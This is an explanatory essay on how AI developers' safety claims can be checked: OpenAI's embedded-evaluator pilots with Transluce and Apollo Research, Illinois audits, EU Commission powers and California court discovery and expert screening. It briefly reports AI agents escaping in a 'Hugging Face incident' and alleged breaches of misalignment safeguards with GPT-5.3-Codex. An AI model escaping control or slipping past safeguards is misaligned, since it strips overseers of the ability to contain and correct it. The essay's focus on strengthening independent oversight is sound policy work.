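Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms. Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

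That last restriction matters in framework disputes because a framework can cover use inside the company. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking an item on misalignment safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex, and that item applied to large-scale internal use. An assessor who found a similar problem in an unreleased model could not tell the public. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so there would be a document the Attorney General could try to obtain.

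Apollo Research agreed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but Apollo might also have to leave out an engineer's statement that the safety committee had never seen a worrying result. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had declined to attest to something. In court, a lawyer could question the engineer under oath.

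Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Assessors working inside a company can examine risks that tests of a finished model can miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped long before there was a final version to test, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify or falsify specific safety claims. That format would suit a court, because the claim's meaning is fixed before testing starts and the assessor doesn't have to decide what the framework requires.

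### Auditors, regulators and courts

All these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies can end them. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit. Auditors are well suited to checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the right people saw the results and whether the safeguards were switched on. What else they can check will depend on their access and expertise. An auditor who only confirmed that the safety committee met and reached a decision would have passed Anthropic's survey, despite the problem evident in its answer options.

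The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. Since August 2026, it has also been able to enforce the rules by requiring changes, restricting or recalling a model, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

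The Commission applies European law, so it can't decide whether a developer broke the California statute. But OpenAI wrote one framework for both jurisdictions, so if the Commission tested a model and found that it had reached one of the framework's tiers, lawyers in California would want the results.

A California court starts with less expertise than any voluntary assessor but has more power to obtain evidence. The state's discovery rules let one side inspect, copy, test or sample the other's electronically stored information. A developer would object that its model is a valuable secret, and a judge might respond by requiring the experts to work on the company's premises under a confidentiality order. The practical problem may be that, by the time of a trial, the developer has retired the model or changed the software around it. Nothing in SB 53 expressly requires the developer to keep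 a working copy.

The judge also screens the experts. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants claimed it would have become one of the world's leading suppliers if the university had run a clinical trial properly. Its expert put the lost profits as high as $1.2 billion. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony as speculation, but also warned that judges screening experts should not choose between competing opinions. By that standard, a judge could exclude a witness who inferred a finished weapon from a quiz score with no reasoning in between, but would have to hear a careful expert who disagreed with the developer.

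| Reviewer | Can it check the process? | Can it rerun tests? | Can it replace the developer's conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, from records and interviews | Sometimes; its October assessment involved no use of unreleased models | No, but it can publish its disagreement |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Within the agreed scope | Yes, on selected models | No |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Yes | Depends on their access and skill | No |
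| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, under European law and subject to the courts |
| California court | Yes | Yes, through experts | Yes, if the state proves its case |

Finding neutral experts could be the hardest part. California judges can appoint their own expert instead of relying on the two sides' witnesses, which suits a dispute about test results, but few neutral experts are available. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and its contributors' jobs suggest why. Since working on the report, one member of the writing group has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A third writer is at Transluce, which is now working inside OpenAI on a pilot it hopes to extend in 2027.

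None of this makes their work unreliable, and people who have never worked with a leading developer may not know enough to be useful. But a judge choosing an expert should ask about future work as well as past payments, because an evaluator that depends on a company for its next round of access could lose that access by testifying against the company.
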